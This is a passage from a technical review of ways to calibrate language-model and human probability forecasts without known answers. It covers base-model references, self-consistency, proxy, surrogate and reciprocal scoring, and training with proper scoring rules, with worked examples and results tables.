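| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, calibrating with the base model worked almost as well as calibrating with known answers. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the ECE fell by almost half but was still three to five times as high as with temperature scaling. Someone who checked only TriviaQA would have expected a much better result on SQuAD. Across all three model families, BaseCal-ReEval reduced the average ECE by about 56%.

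Larger models were easier to correct. On TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 from 0.341 to 0.112 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.209 to 0.044 at 72 billion. Tan and colleagues attribute this to larger base models being better calibrated.

BaseCal-Proj also transferred well between the four free-form datasets. For LLaMA, learning the map on a different dataset barely changed the average ECE. Temperature scaling's ECE rose by 0.089 on average in the same test, because the right temperature depends on how accurate the model is on each dataset. BaseCal-Proj's stability is an advantage over using a small set of answers from the wrong population. However, its calibration can be stable across datasets and still poor, as the SQuAD figures show.

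### Agreement between samples

A model can serve as its own reference if it answers the same question more than once. Language models generate text partly at random, so a second response may contradict the first. Self-consistency is the probability that a new response gives the same answer as the original. It tends to be higher for correct answers, but measuring it accurately takes many responses to each question.

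Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, collect only two responses to each of several hundred questions and record a 1 if the responses agree and a 0 if they don't. They also record a confidence score for the first response, such as the average probability of its words. Then they fit a rising curve that predicts agreement from the score. On a new question, the model responds once, and the curve converts that response's score into a confidence.

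A single 1 or 0, recording whether a second response agrees with the first, is a poor estimate of a question's self-consistency, but it is right on average. The same is true of the noisy weights that replace missing answers in random groups. If 100 responses have scores near 95% and the second responses agree with 70 of them, the curve maps 95% to about 70%.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the resulting confidences become calibrated to self-consistency as the number of questions, n, grows, however poor the original score is. The error shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to n^(−1/6). With 400 questions, the main factor in the bound is about 0.9, before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight for their experiments.

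Calibration to self-consistency is also not the same as calibration to the truth. At any given confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the sum of two parts:

- the gap between confidence and average self-consistency, which the method reduces;
- the gap between average self-consistency and accuracy, which it can't measure.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the curve will assign it a high confidence.

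In practice, agreement was a good guide. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before answering) on two sets of mathematics problems, and six of them on three sets of factual questions. The table shows averages over the 36 combinations of model and question set.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
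| Confidence stated in words | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Word probabilities recalibrated on agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Score learned from agreement, two responses per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 further responses at the time of use | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Score learned from the correct answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Recalibrating the word probabilities on agreement removed about two thirds of the ECE without using any correct answers, but it hardly changed the AUC. To improve the ranking, the researchers trained a simple model to predict agreement from the language model's internal activations, then recalibrated its output in the same way. Activations from a separate model, given only the question and response, worked almost as well. The method could therefore work with commercial systems that provide only text.

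Sampling 100 more responses to each question gave the best Brier score and AUC in the table, better than training on correct answers. These responses provide new information about each question, while the other methods use only one response.

The results were weaker on factual questions than in mathematics. When agreement was measured across 100 responses, its ECE was 0.037 in mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions, which suggests that the models more often repeated the same mistakes on factual questions. A curve fitted on one set of questions could also worsen calibration on another. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the curve for word probabilities on one set of mathematics problems and used it on the other, the average ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities.

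### When base models fail as references

Zollo and colleagues also tried base models as references for five reasoning models in the Qwen3 family, following the approaches of Luo and Tan, but the results were poor. For Qwen3-8B, the base model's probabilities for the full response had a calibration error (a root-mean-square version of ECE) of 0.280, compared with 0.124 for agreement among 100 responses. Using the probabilities of the final answer alone raised the error to 0.664.

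The full-response probabilities also ranked responses poorly. Their AUC, averaged over the five datasets, was between 0.34 and 0.43 for every model, which is worse than guessing. The base model tended to give wrong responses higher probabilities than right ones. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike the text base models learned from, so the models' probabilities no longer track correctness.

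Qwen3-8B's base model had a different task on MMLU-Redux, so its success there need not contradict this result. It chose its own options, and its ECE of 0.031 measures how well calibrated its confidence in those choices was. Kong and colleagues also used the base model's probability for the option that the instruction-tuned model had chosen after reasoning. This gave an ECE of 0.123, hardly better than the uncorrected 0.127. A base model may thus be calibrated about its own answers but not about answers that another model reached by reasoning. The projection requires only that the base model be calibrated about its own answers, which gives it an advantage for reasoning models. Tan and colleagues tested mainly short factual answers and list complex reasoning among the tasks they left unexplored.

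### Grounds for trusting the reference

All these methods need some reason to believe that the reference is calibrated, and the forecasts alone can't provide it. In the example of the 100 claims, the stronger model's 90% and 10% might be correct and the reference too cautious, with its 60% claims true 74% of the time and its 40% claims true 26% of the time. The two models' forecasts would conflict in the same way, but the projection would make correct forecasts underconfident and worsen the Brier score by 0.01.

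A reference model can also make the same errors as the stronger model. A base model and its instruction-tuned version learned from much of the same text, so both may repeat a popular misconception. They can be mutually calibrated even if both are equally overconfident about the same claims.

Kong and colleagues prove a bound for a reference that is only approximately calibrated. The improvement in the score is at least

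A − B√ε,

where A is the gain that a perfect reference would guarantee, ε is the reference's average calibration error added up over the possible outcomes, and B grows with the size of the correction. For the Brier score, B is twice the root-mean-square change in the forecast probabilities, taken over all the outcomes.

The bound is very strict. For the 100 claims, it guarantees an improvement only if the reference's forecasts are off by less than 0.25 percentage points on average. Calculating the example directly shows that the correction helps as long as they are off by less than five points. This factor of twenty comes from a step in the proof that replaces a squared error with an absolute one. Kong and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the method works with larger errors than the bound allows. Ministral's base model had an ECE of 0.135 on CommonsenseQA, yet it helped reduce the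 instruction-tuned model's error by two thirds.

They recommend using the method only when there is prior knowledge about the reference or a small set of answered questions to test it on. To find out how many answers such a test needs, they repeatedly drew random samples and compared the ECEs of the base and instruction-tuned models. They looked for the smallest sample size at which the base model had the lower ECE at least 97.5% of the time. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, fewer than 200 answers were enough on average. The ninth, Ministral on CommonsenseQA, needed 750 because the model's two versions had similar calibration errors.

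This test shows which model is better calibrated, but not whether that model is calibrated well enough. Someone with 200 answers could also use them to fit a temperature directly, which might make the reference model unnecessary. The reference model is most useful when there are too few answers to fit one reliably but enough to reveal a large difference in calibration between the two models.

The answers also have to come from the same kind of questions as the ones that need correcting. The evidence for base models comes mostly from exam and trivia questions with known answers, and BaseCal's results varied widely even among those. Calibration can't be checked this way on long-range forecasts or open research questions. For forecasts of world events, a human crowd with a long record of resolved questions is a better-supported reference than a base model.

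## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Forecasting tournaments already use human crowds as references. A tournament ranks or pays people for accuracy, which is impossible when the question is about the year 2100 or a policy that nobody adopted. Several methods, known as peer prediction, instead score each forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts. Researchers designed most of them to reward honesty and effort, but the scores can also identify accurate forecasters, and one method can estimate a calibration curve.

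### A crowd estimate in place of the outcome

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the outcome in the Brier score with an estimate of the event's probability, called a proxy. If the proxy is c, a forecast of p gets a penalty of (p − c)². Forecasts can therefore be scored before the outcome is known, so an intelligence agency could test job candidates on geopolitical questions and hire the best ones the same month.

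The method works if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the event's true probability q. The expected penalty is then

(p − q)² + Var(c),

while the expected Brier score, as shown earlier, has q(1 − q) in place of Var(c). The forecast affects only the first term, so honest reporting is still the best strategy, and over many questions the same forecasters come out ahead. The levels differ, however, so a proxy score of 0.02 doesn't mean a Brier score of 0.02.

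Scoring against a biased proxy rewards forecasters who share its bias. If an event has a 70% chance and the proxy is 60%, a forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.01, while one who says 60% gets a perfect score.

Averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore doubled the log-odds of the average, which turns 70% into about 84%, and scored forecasts against this proxy instead of the real outcome. They tested the method on 426 forecasters and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which made geopolitical forecasts for the US intelligence community. Proxy scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as real Brier scores did, and were competitive with them when there were few questions. This may be because real outcomes add more luck to the scores. Against the real outcome, a forecast of 70% gets either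 0.09 or 0.49, however good it was, whereas a crowd estimate varies much less.

### A noisy verdict with known error rates

Surrogate scoring accepts a biased substitute for the answer and corrects for the bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from a verdict of "true" or "false" on each claim. The verdict may often be wrong, but its error rates are known. Let m be the share of true claims that the verdict misses, and a the share of false claims that it accepts. For a given forecast, let T be the penalty if the claim is true and F the penalty if it is false. The surrogate penalty is

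((1 − a)T − mF) / (1 − a − m) if the verdict is "true", and
((1 − m)F − aT) / (1 − a − m) if the verdict is "false".

On average this equals the real penalty. If the claim is true, the verdict is "true" with probability 1 − m and "false" with probability m. The expected value of the numerator is

(1 − m)((1 − a)T − mF) + m((1 − m)F − aT)
= ((1 − m)(1 − a) − ma)T
= (1 − a − m)T.

Dividing by 1 − a − m leaves T. The same steps give F for a false claim.

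Suppose the verdicts are wrong for 20% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A forecast of 70% has a Brier penalty of T = 0.09 if the claim is true and F = 0.49 if it is false.

- After a "true" verdict, the surrogate penalty is (0.7 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49) / 0.5 = −0.07.
- After a "false" verdict, it is (0.8 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.09) / 0.5 = 0.73.

If the claim is true, the average is 0.8 × (−0.07) + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.09. If it is false, the average is 0.3 × (−0.07) + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.49. Both averages equal the score the forecast would get if the true answer were known.

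The correction makes individual scores noisy, as the weights for random groups do. In this example, the average over 100 questions would typically be off by about 0.03 or 0.04. If the verdicts were wrong 40% of the time in both directions, it would be off by about 0.1. When a and m add up to 1, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The same correction gives a calibration curve. If an AI system assigns 90% to a set of claims, and 65% of the verdicts on them are "true", the estimated share of true claims is

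(0.65 − a) / (1 − a − m) = (0.65 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 70%.

The system would be overconfident by 20 points, assuming the verdicts have the same error rates for these claims as for the rest.

### Error rates from agreement

The error rates are aggregate statistics because they measure how often the verdicts are wrong, but not which ones. One could measure them on a sample of questions with known answers. Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from agreement among forecasters, with almost no outside information.

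They take the verdicts from the forecasters themselves. (A forecast of 70% becomes a "true" verdict with probability 70%.) If B is the base rate, then the chances that one, two or three randomly chosen people all give the verdict "true" on the same claim are

B(1 − m) + (1 − B)a,
B(1 − m)² + (1 − B)a²,
B(1 − m)³ + (1 − B)a³.

Anyone can measure these three chances by counting. If they are 50%, 31% and 22.1%, a base rate of 40% and the example's error rates, m = 20% and a = 30%, satisfy the equations.

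A mirror-image solution fits equally well, as in the earlier method of estimating classifiers' error rates from agreement. In it, 60% of the claims are true, and people miss 70% of the true claims and accept 80% of the false ones. Knowing whether more than half of the claims are true is enough to choose between the two solutions, and so to recover the exact base rate and both error rates.

The equations are valid only if the questions are similar enough for the same error rates to apply to all of them. People must also make mistakes independently, so that one person's error on a claim doesn't make another person's error on it more likely. If people tend to make the same mistakes, the squares and cubes in the equations are wrong.

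### Peer scores and real accuracy

Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of questions with known answers. The table shows four of them.

| Questions | Real m and a | Estimated m and a |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 45%, 22% | 45%, 22% |
| General knowledge | 49%, 45% | 35%, 31% |
| Skin lesions | 29%, 43% | 13%, 29% |
| Prices of artworks | 26%, 67% | 23%, 59% |

The estimates were exact in one case but much too low for general knowledge and skin lesions, as would happen if people made the same mistakes. People who share a misconception agree with one another, and the equations treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Across the seven sets, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a person's surrogate score and real Brier score ranged from about 0.04 to 0.14. A difference of 0.14 is more than half the gap between a perfect score and the score for always saying 50%. Surrogate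 scores also tracked real Brier scores well in a larger competition, where over 1,000 people forecast more than 100 geopolitical events.

In a later paper, *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen extended the tests to 14 datasets of human forecasts. They found that surrogate scores reflected people's real accuracy better than other peer prediction methods did.

Peer scores can also identify whose forecasts to trust. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) ranked forecasters by five kinds of peer score, including proxy and surrogate scores. For each question, they averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth of all forecasters, or of the top ten people if that was more. The table gives Brier scores on the scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25.

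| Questions | Average of everyone | Chosen by surrogate score | Chosen by proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| One year of the Good Judgment Project | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| US state capitals (one of three sets) | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
| Prices of artworks (one of two sets) | 0.237 | 0.261 | 0.268 |

Choosing people by peer score lowered the average Brier score by more than a fifth without using any answers. Among the people whom all five methods placed in the top 30%, about 60% belonged there, twice the share expected from random selection.

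On one set of art prices, however, the chosen group did worse than the whole crowd and worse than always saying 50%. The error rates in Liu and Chen's table suggest why. People mistook two thirds of the cheaper works for expensive ones, so anyone who agreed with the others was often wrong.

These experiments tested whether peer scores can rank people and improve averages. They did not test calibration curves recovered from verdicts.

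### Paying for forecasts of replications

The SCORE programme needed a method like this because most of its forecasts would never be checked against a result. Liu and colleagues, who ran its Replication Markets project, were collecting judgments on thousands of research claims, but the programme planned only about 250 replications. In an ordinary prediction market, traders would have a reason to concentrate on the claims they expected to be replicated. The project therefore combined its markets with surveys that used surrogate scoring to reward people whether or not anyone repeated the study.

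Replication forecasts fit fairly well with the assumption that questions look similar beforehand. Liu, Wang and Chen give studies from the same journal and year as an example. The assumption that forecasters err independently is harder to defend, because forecasters who all distrust surprising findings with small samples will make the same mistake whenever such a finding is sound. The agreement equations also produce an estimate of the base rate, which could be checked against a replication rate measured on a suitable sample. If the two differ widely, at least one assumption has failed.

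### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters know that their target is other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong track records into separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same research.

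But forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on answers that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if their forecasts of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century all match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. The lazy outcomes disappear if one person always does the work, the others know this, and the prize is worth the effort.

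Karger and colleagues' first study tested whether the method makes forecasts less accurate. In June 2021, they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group could win $100 bonuses for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third was offered only a lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

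| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error over five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Bonus for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Bonus for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The figures are medians. Errors are given in standard deviations above or below the lottery group's mean, so lower is better.

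The two bonus groups' best guesses were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. Across all the percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03).

The second measure is a weak test of calibration, though. It adds up the squared distances from the outcome to the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, so a forecaster could improve their expected result by claiming certainty and giving the same number for all five. The study is therefore good evidence about best guesses but not about whether people stated the right amount of uncertainty. The participants also had a good target, since the superforecasters were more accurate than they were.

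### A tournament on pandemic policies

The second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could ever resolve. In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to predict American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The teams also predicted deaths under 11 policies and two combinations of policies, but covered only some of these for 2021.

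Forecasters had to assume that the government would impose each policy immediately. Asking only how many people would die "if a mask mandate passes" could have been misleading, because governments are more likely to pass mandates when an outbreak is bad. A forecaster might then predict more deaths with the mandate even while believing that masks save lives.

The teams worked separately for two weeks, and each person's pay depended on how close their forecasts came to the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved, with rank correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Their combined forecasts supported a package of mask mandates, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the teams expected to prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020.

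Later research provides only a rough check on the teams' rankings. It supported their low rankings for contact tracing and for bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, but Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check and were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who predicted the real figures would probably have earned less than one who shared the general optimism.

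In an anonymous survey completed by 19 participants, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward a shared error as if it were the truth. This is clearest in the agreement equations. Suppose everybody gives the same verdict on every claim, and 60% of the verdicts are "true". The chance that any one person says "true" is then 60%, and so is the chance that any two or three people all say it. The equations give error rates of zero and a base rate of 60%, even if every verdict is wrong.

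Partly shared errors can distort a calibration curve too. In the earlier example, 65% of the verdicts on claims an AI system made with 90% confidence were "true", which implied that 70% of the claims were true. But the AI and the people judging its claims may find the same false claims convincing. If the people accept half of the false claims in this set instead of the usual 30%, then 65% of the verdicts would be "true" when only half of the claims are, and the system would be overconfident by 40 percentage points instead of 20.

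Karger and colleagues' main reply is to use skilled forecasters. If the other team has a good record, a participant has less reason to expect it to be biased and to adjust for that bias. But forecasters build their records on questions that can be resolved, and the COVID-19 teams also had good records.

Separate teams prevent collusion, and large teams reduce the temptation to ignore private information. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a participant on the other team who has read it can assume that someone on that team has too. With a dozen people, the chance rises to 28%. Separating the teams doesn't address information that both share, such as a well-known epidemiological model.

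Shared information can get too much weight even when every forecaster is competent. Suppose all the forecasters have seen a model that predicts 200,000 deaths, and each has also made an equally reliable independent estimate. A forecaster whose own estimate is 300,000 should put the death toll at 250,000, but should expect the others' forecasts to average about 225,000, because they will also average their estimates with the model. Since everyone can reason this way, they all move closer to the model. If they care only about the reward, the process stops when everyone reports 200,000 and the independent estimates are lost. This problem does not arise in Karger and colleagues' formal model because its forecasters have no shared information.

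Organisers can reduce the distortion by mixing in questions they can later resolve, as long as forecasters can't tell which ones they are. If the forecaster in the example expects half of the questions to be scored against reality, the best report rises to about 233,000. If the forecaster expects only a tenth to be, it is about 209,000. Making the rewards on resolved questions ten times as large would raise the second figure to about 234,000. This doesn't work when every question of a given kind is unresolvable, because forecasters will recognise those questions.

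Another approach asks people for their own forecasts and for what they think others will forecast. A gap between the two can show that people know something they don't expect others to know. The "minimal pivoting" method doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of other people's forecasts. If people say 60% on average but expect others to say 70%, the result is 50%. On the seven datasets where Wang and colleagues could test it, this method had an average Brier score of 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.205 from averaging everyone's forecasts. The people chosen by surrogate score did better, at 0.166.

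### Existential risk

Reciprocal scoring is especially attractive for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, because the answers may come too late or nobody may be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed using it alongside ordinary accuracy scores. The Forecasting Research Institute used it that year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what other participants would say. The organisers could score the predictions about other participants even for questions about 2100.

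The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. Months of exchanging arguments changed few minds. A participant could have earned an excellent reciprocal score by predicting both medians correctly, but that would not show which median was closer to the truth. Correcting an AI system's forecast to match the experts would give a probability six times as high as correcting it to match the superforecasters.

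### Training an AI calibrator on human forecasts

Human forecasts can also help train a calibrator for AI. Dai and colleagues built the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and gives a corrected forecast. It is trained on the outcomes of past questions and the spread of human forecasts on them.

The calibrator gives each event a range of possible probabilities, described by a beta distribution. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but the second is much narrower.

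Outcomes alone can't determine how wide the calibrator's distribution should be, because each event resolves only once and the log score depends only on the distribution's mean. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for differences between the calibrator's distribution and the distribution of human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, the human distribution reflects how much people disagreed, while for Polymarket it reflects how the price moved over time, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

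They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on the later questions they had set aside. The calibrator corrected forecasts from seven language models, and the table shows results for two of them.

| Forecasts | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier score | AUC | ECE | Qwen3-8B: Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.164 |
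| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 | 0.151 | 0.633 | 0.094 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.138 | 0.662 | 0.044 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.050 |

Adding the human forecasts slightly improved the Brier score (by 0.001 to 0.003) and the AUC (by 0.002 to 0.013) for all seven models. The ECE improved for four models and worsened for three, so the benefit was more consistent for ranking than for calibration. Only 17% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 17% would have given a Brier score of 0.141. The best corrected forecasts improved on that by only 0.016.

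The width of the calibrator's distribution also predicted its errors better than the language models' stated confidence did. Part of the link between width and error is automatic, because forecasts near 50% tend to have both wider distributions and larger Brier scores.

For Claude Sonnet 4, training on human forecasts alone gave a Brier score of 0.125 and an AUC of 0.744, about the same as training on both forecasts and outcomes. The crowd's forecasts could therefore replace thousands of outcomes as training data. However, Dai and colleagues used the answers to 1,917 further questions to choose among trained versions, so the result may still depend partly on outcomes.

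The calibrator learned from a very accurate crowd, whose Brier score on the training questions was 0.085, compared with an average of 0.196 for the language models. Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of worse human forecasts. When they moved every human forecast halfway towards 50%, the calibrator's ECE for Claude rose from 0.036 to 0.174, which was worse than the 0.104 of Claude's uncorrected forecasts, even though the calibrator was also learning from the real outcomes. Adding ten percentage points to every human forecast raised the ECE to 0.109. The AUC barely changed in either case, so the calibrator still ranked events about as well while copying the crowd's bias.

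## Carrying calibration over from questions that have answers

The main alternative to aggregate statistics is to recalibrate or train a model on questions with known answers, then trust its probabilities on questions that nobody can check. Developers can then compare each forecast with its own answer, which population totals don't allow, but only on a different set of questions from the ones nobody can check.

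### What has to stay the same

The method works if a given forecast means the same thing in both sets:

P(true | forecast = p, resolved) = P(true | forecast = p, unresolved), for every p in use.

Calibration can fail to carry over even if the forecaster doesn't change. Suppose a model assigns 80% to many predictions about elections, of which 90% come true, and to many about product launches, of which 60% come true. If two thirds of the resolved predictions are about elections, 80% of them come true overall and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If four fifths of the unresolved predictions are about launches, only 66% of them will come true.

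Waiting for answers can also distort the sample. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 100 events will happen by 2050, and 40 of them will, including ten by 2030. In 2030 the answer to every resolved question is "yes", because a question can't resolve to "no" before 2050. A model trained on those ten answers would learn that such events always happen, although only 30 of the other 90 will. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, but those questions either had short deadlines or were asked long ago.

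### Training with a proper score

Recalibration adjusts probabilities a model has already stated, whereas training can change how the model reaches them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning usually rewards a language model only for correct answers, which encourages it to guess when it is uncertain. The remedy is to make the model state a probability and to reward the model using a proper scoring rule.

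In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this to news events. They generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from articles published before a cutoff date, and a separate model looked up the outcomes in later articles. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, saw only the earlier articles. It forecast each event four times, and training made forecasts with above-average log scores more likely.

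If the event happened and the four forecasts were 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the training rewarded the 90% forecast most. This may reward luck on a single question, but because the log score is proper, forecasts that match the observed frequency get the highest average reward over thousands of questions.

The researchers tested the model on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

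| Model | News questions: Brier score | ECE | Metaculus: Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The trained model outperformed a model seven times its size. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about two thirds on questions like those it was trained on and by about half on Metaculus questions, so most of the improvement in calibration carried over to questions that other people had written.

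Open-ended questions need a different reward, because the model has to propose an answer as well as a probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found that a Brier reward alone discouraged guessing. Under their version of the score, an answer with probability a of being right scores a² on average if the model states its confidence honestly, and answering "Unknown" with no confidence scores zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore averages only 0.0025, and the model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for each correct answer raises that average to 0.0525. The model still does best by stating its confidence honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

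### The choice of scoring rule

All proper scores have the same best forecast, but training is finite, and the scores differ in which mistakes they penalise most. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five of these scores. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and deadline.

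| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Every reward improved on the untrained model, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. This rule weights errors near 50% more than a thousand times as heavily as errors near 10%, so it is poorly suited to a dataset of mostly unlikely events. The other four rules differed little, and the main comparison trained each model only once. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

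Knowing the base rate could have provided part of these gains without any individual answers. The gap between a model's average forecast and the base rate can't exceed its ECE, so shifting every forecast by that gap could have improved GPT-OSS-120B's Brier score by at most 0.110², or 0.012 (ignoring any further gain from capping). Training with the Brier reward improved it by 0.021. For Qwen3-32B on Metaculus, the shift could have improved the score by at most 0.047, and training improved it by 0.068. In both experiments, training on individual answers therefore helped substantially more than a perfect base rate could have.

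### A forecaster trained to search

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a forecaster useful. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to search the web and then forecast, using filters to keep out anything published after the cutoff. They trained it with a Brier reward on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones. Training reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.128.

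Part of that remaining error is probably noise. With 265 questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. The comparison with the untrained model is also imperfect, because that model gave forecasts for only 79% of the questions and the trained one for almost all of them.

The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four commercial models in the test. Both did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by keeping only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff. Market prices still scored 0.189 on these questions, which shows that useful information was available.

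### Biological hypotheses

The most direct comparison between a base rate and individual answers comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built EDB-Bio, a benchmark in which a model reads up to 16 experimental results and gives the probability that a further experiment will support a hypothesis. It covers three domains:

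- Drug effects: whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- Gene dependency: whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow.
- Genetic associations: whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

For example, one hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes experiments where the gene's activity fell in lung cells and rose in skin cells after treatment with the drug. In the hidden experiment, the gene's activity increased.

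Each domain has 32,000 hypotheses for training and 2,000 for testing. The researchers chose them so that half are supported. The table shows averages across the three domains, and its calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. Ibis0 refers to the versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
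| Claude Opus 5 after Platt scaling | 0.200 | 0.031 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol after Platt scaling | 0.206 | 0.024 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3, untrained, no written reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%. Their probabilities were much too low on average.

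The benchmark's design may explain much of this. In the original data, about 9% of drug measurements were significant, and cells depended on the gene in 9.7% of the gene and cell line pairs. A model that accounted for these low rates would start from a low probability, and the prompts left out that half of the benchmark's hypotheses were supported. Claude's errors fit this explanation. Its calibration error was 0.33 for drug effects and 0.31 for gene dependency, but 0.08 for genetic associations, where the source catalogue consists mostly of positive findings.

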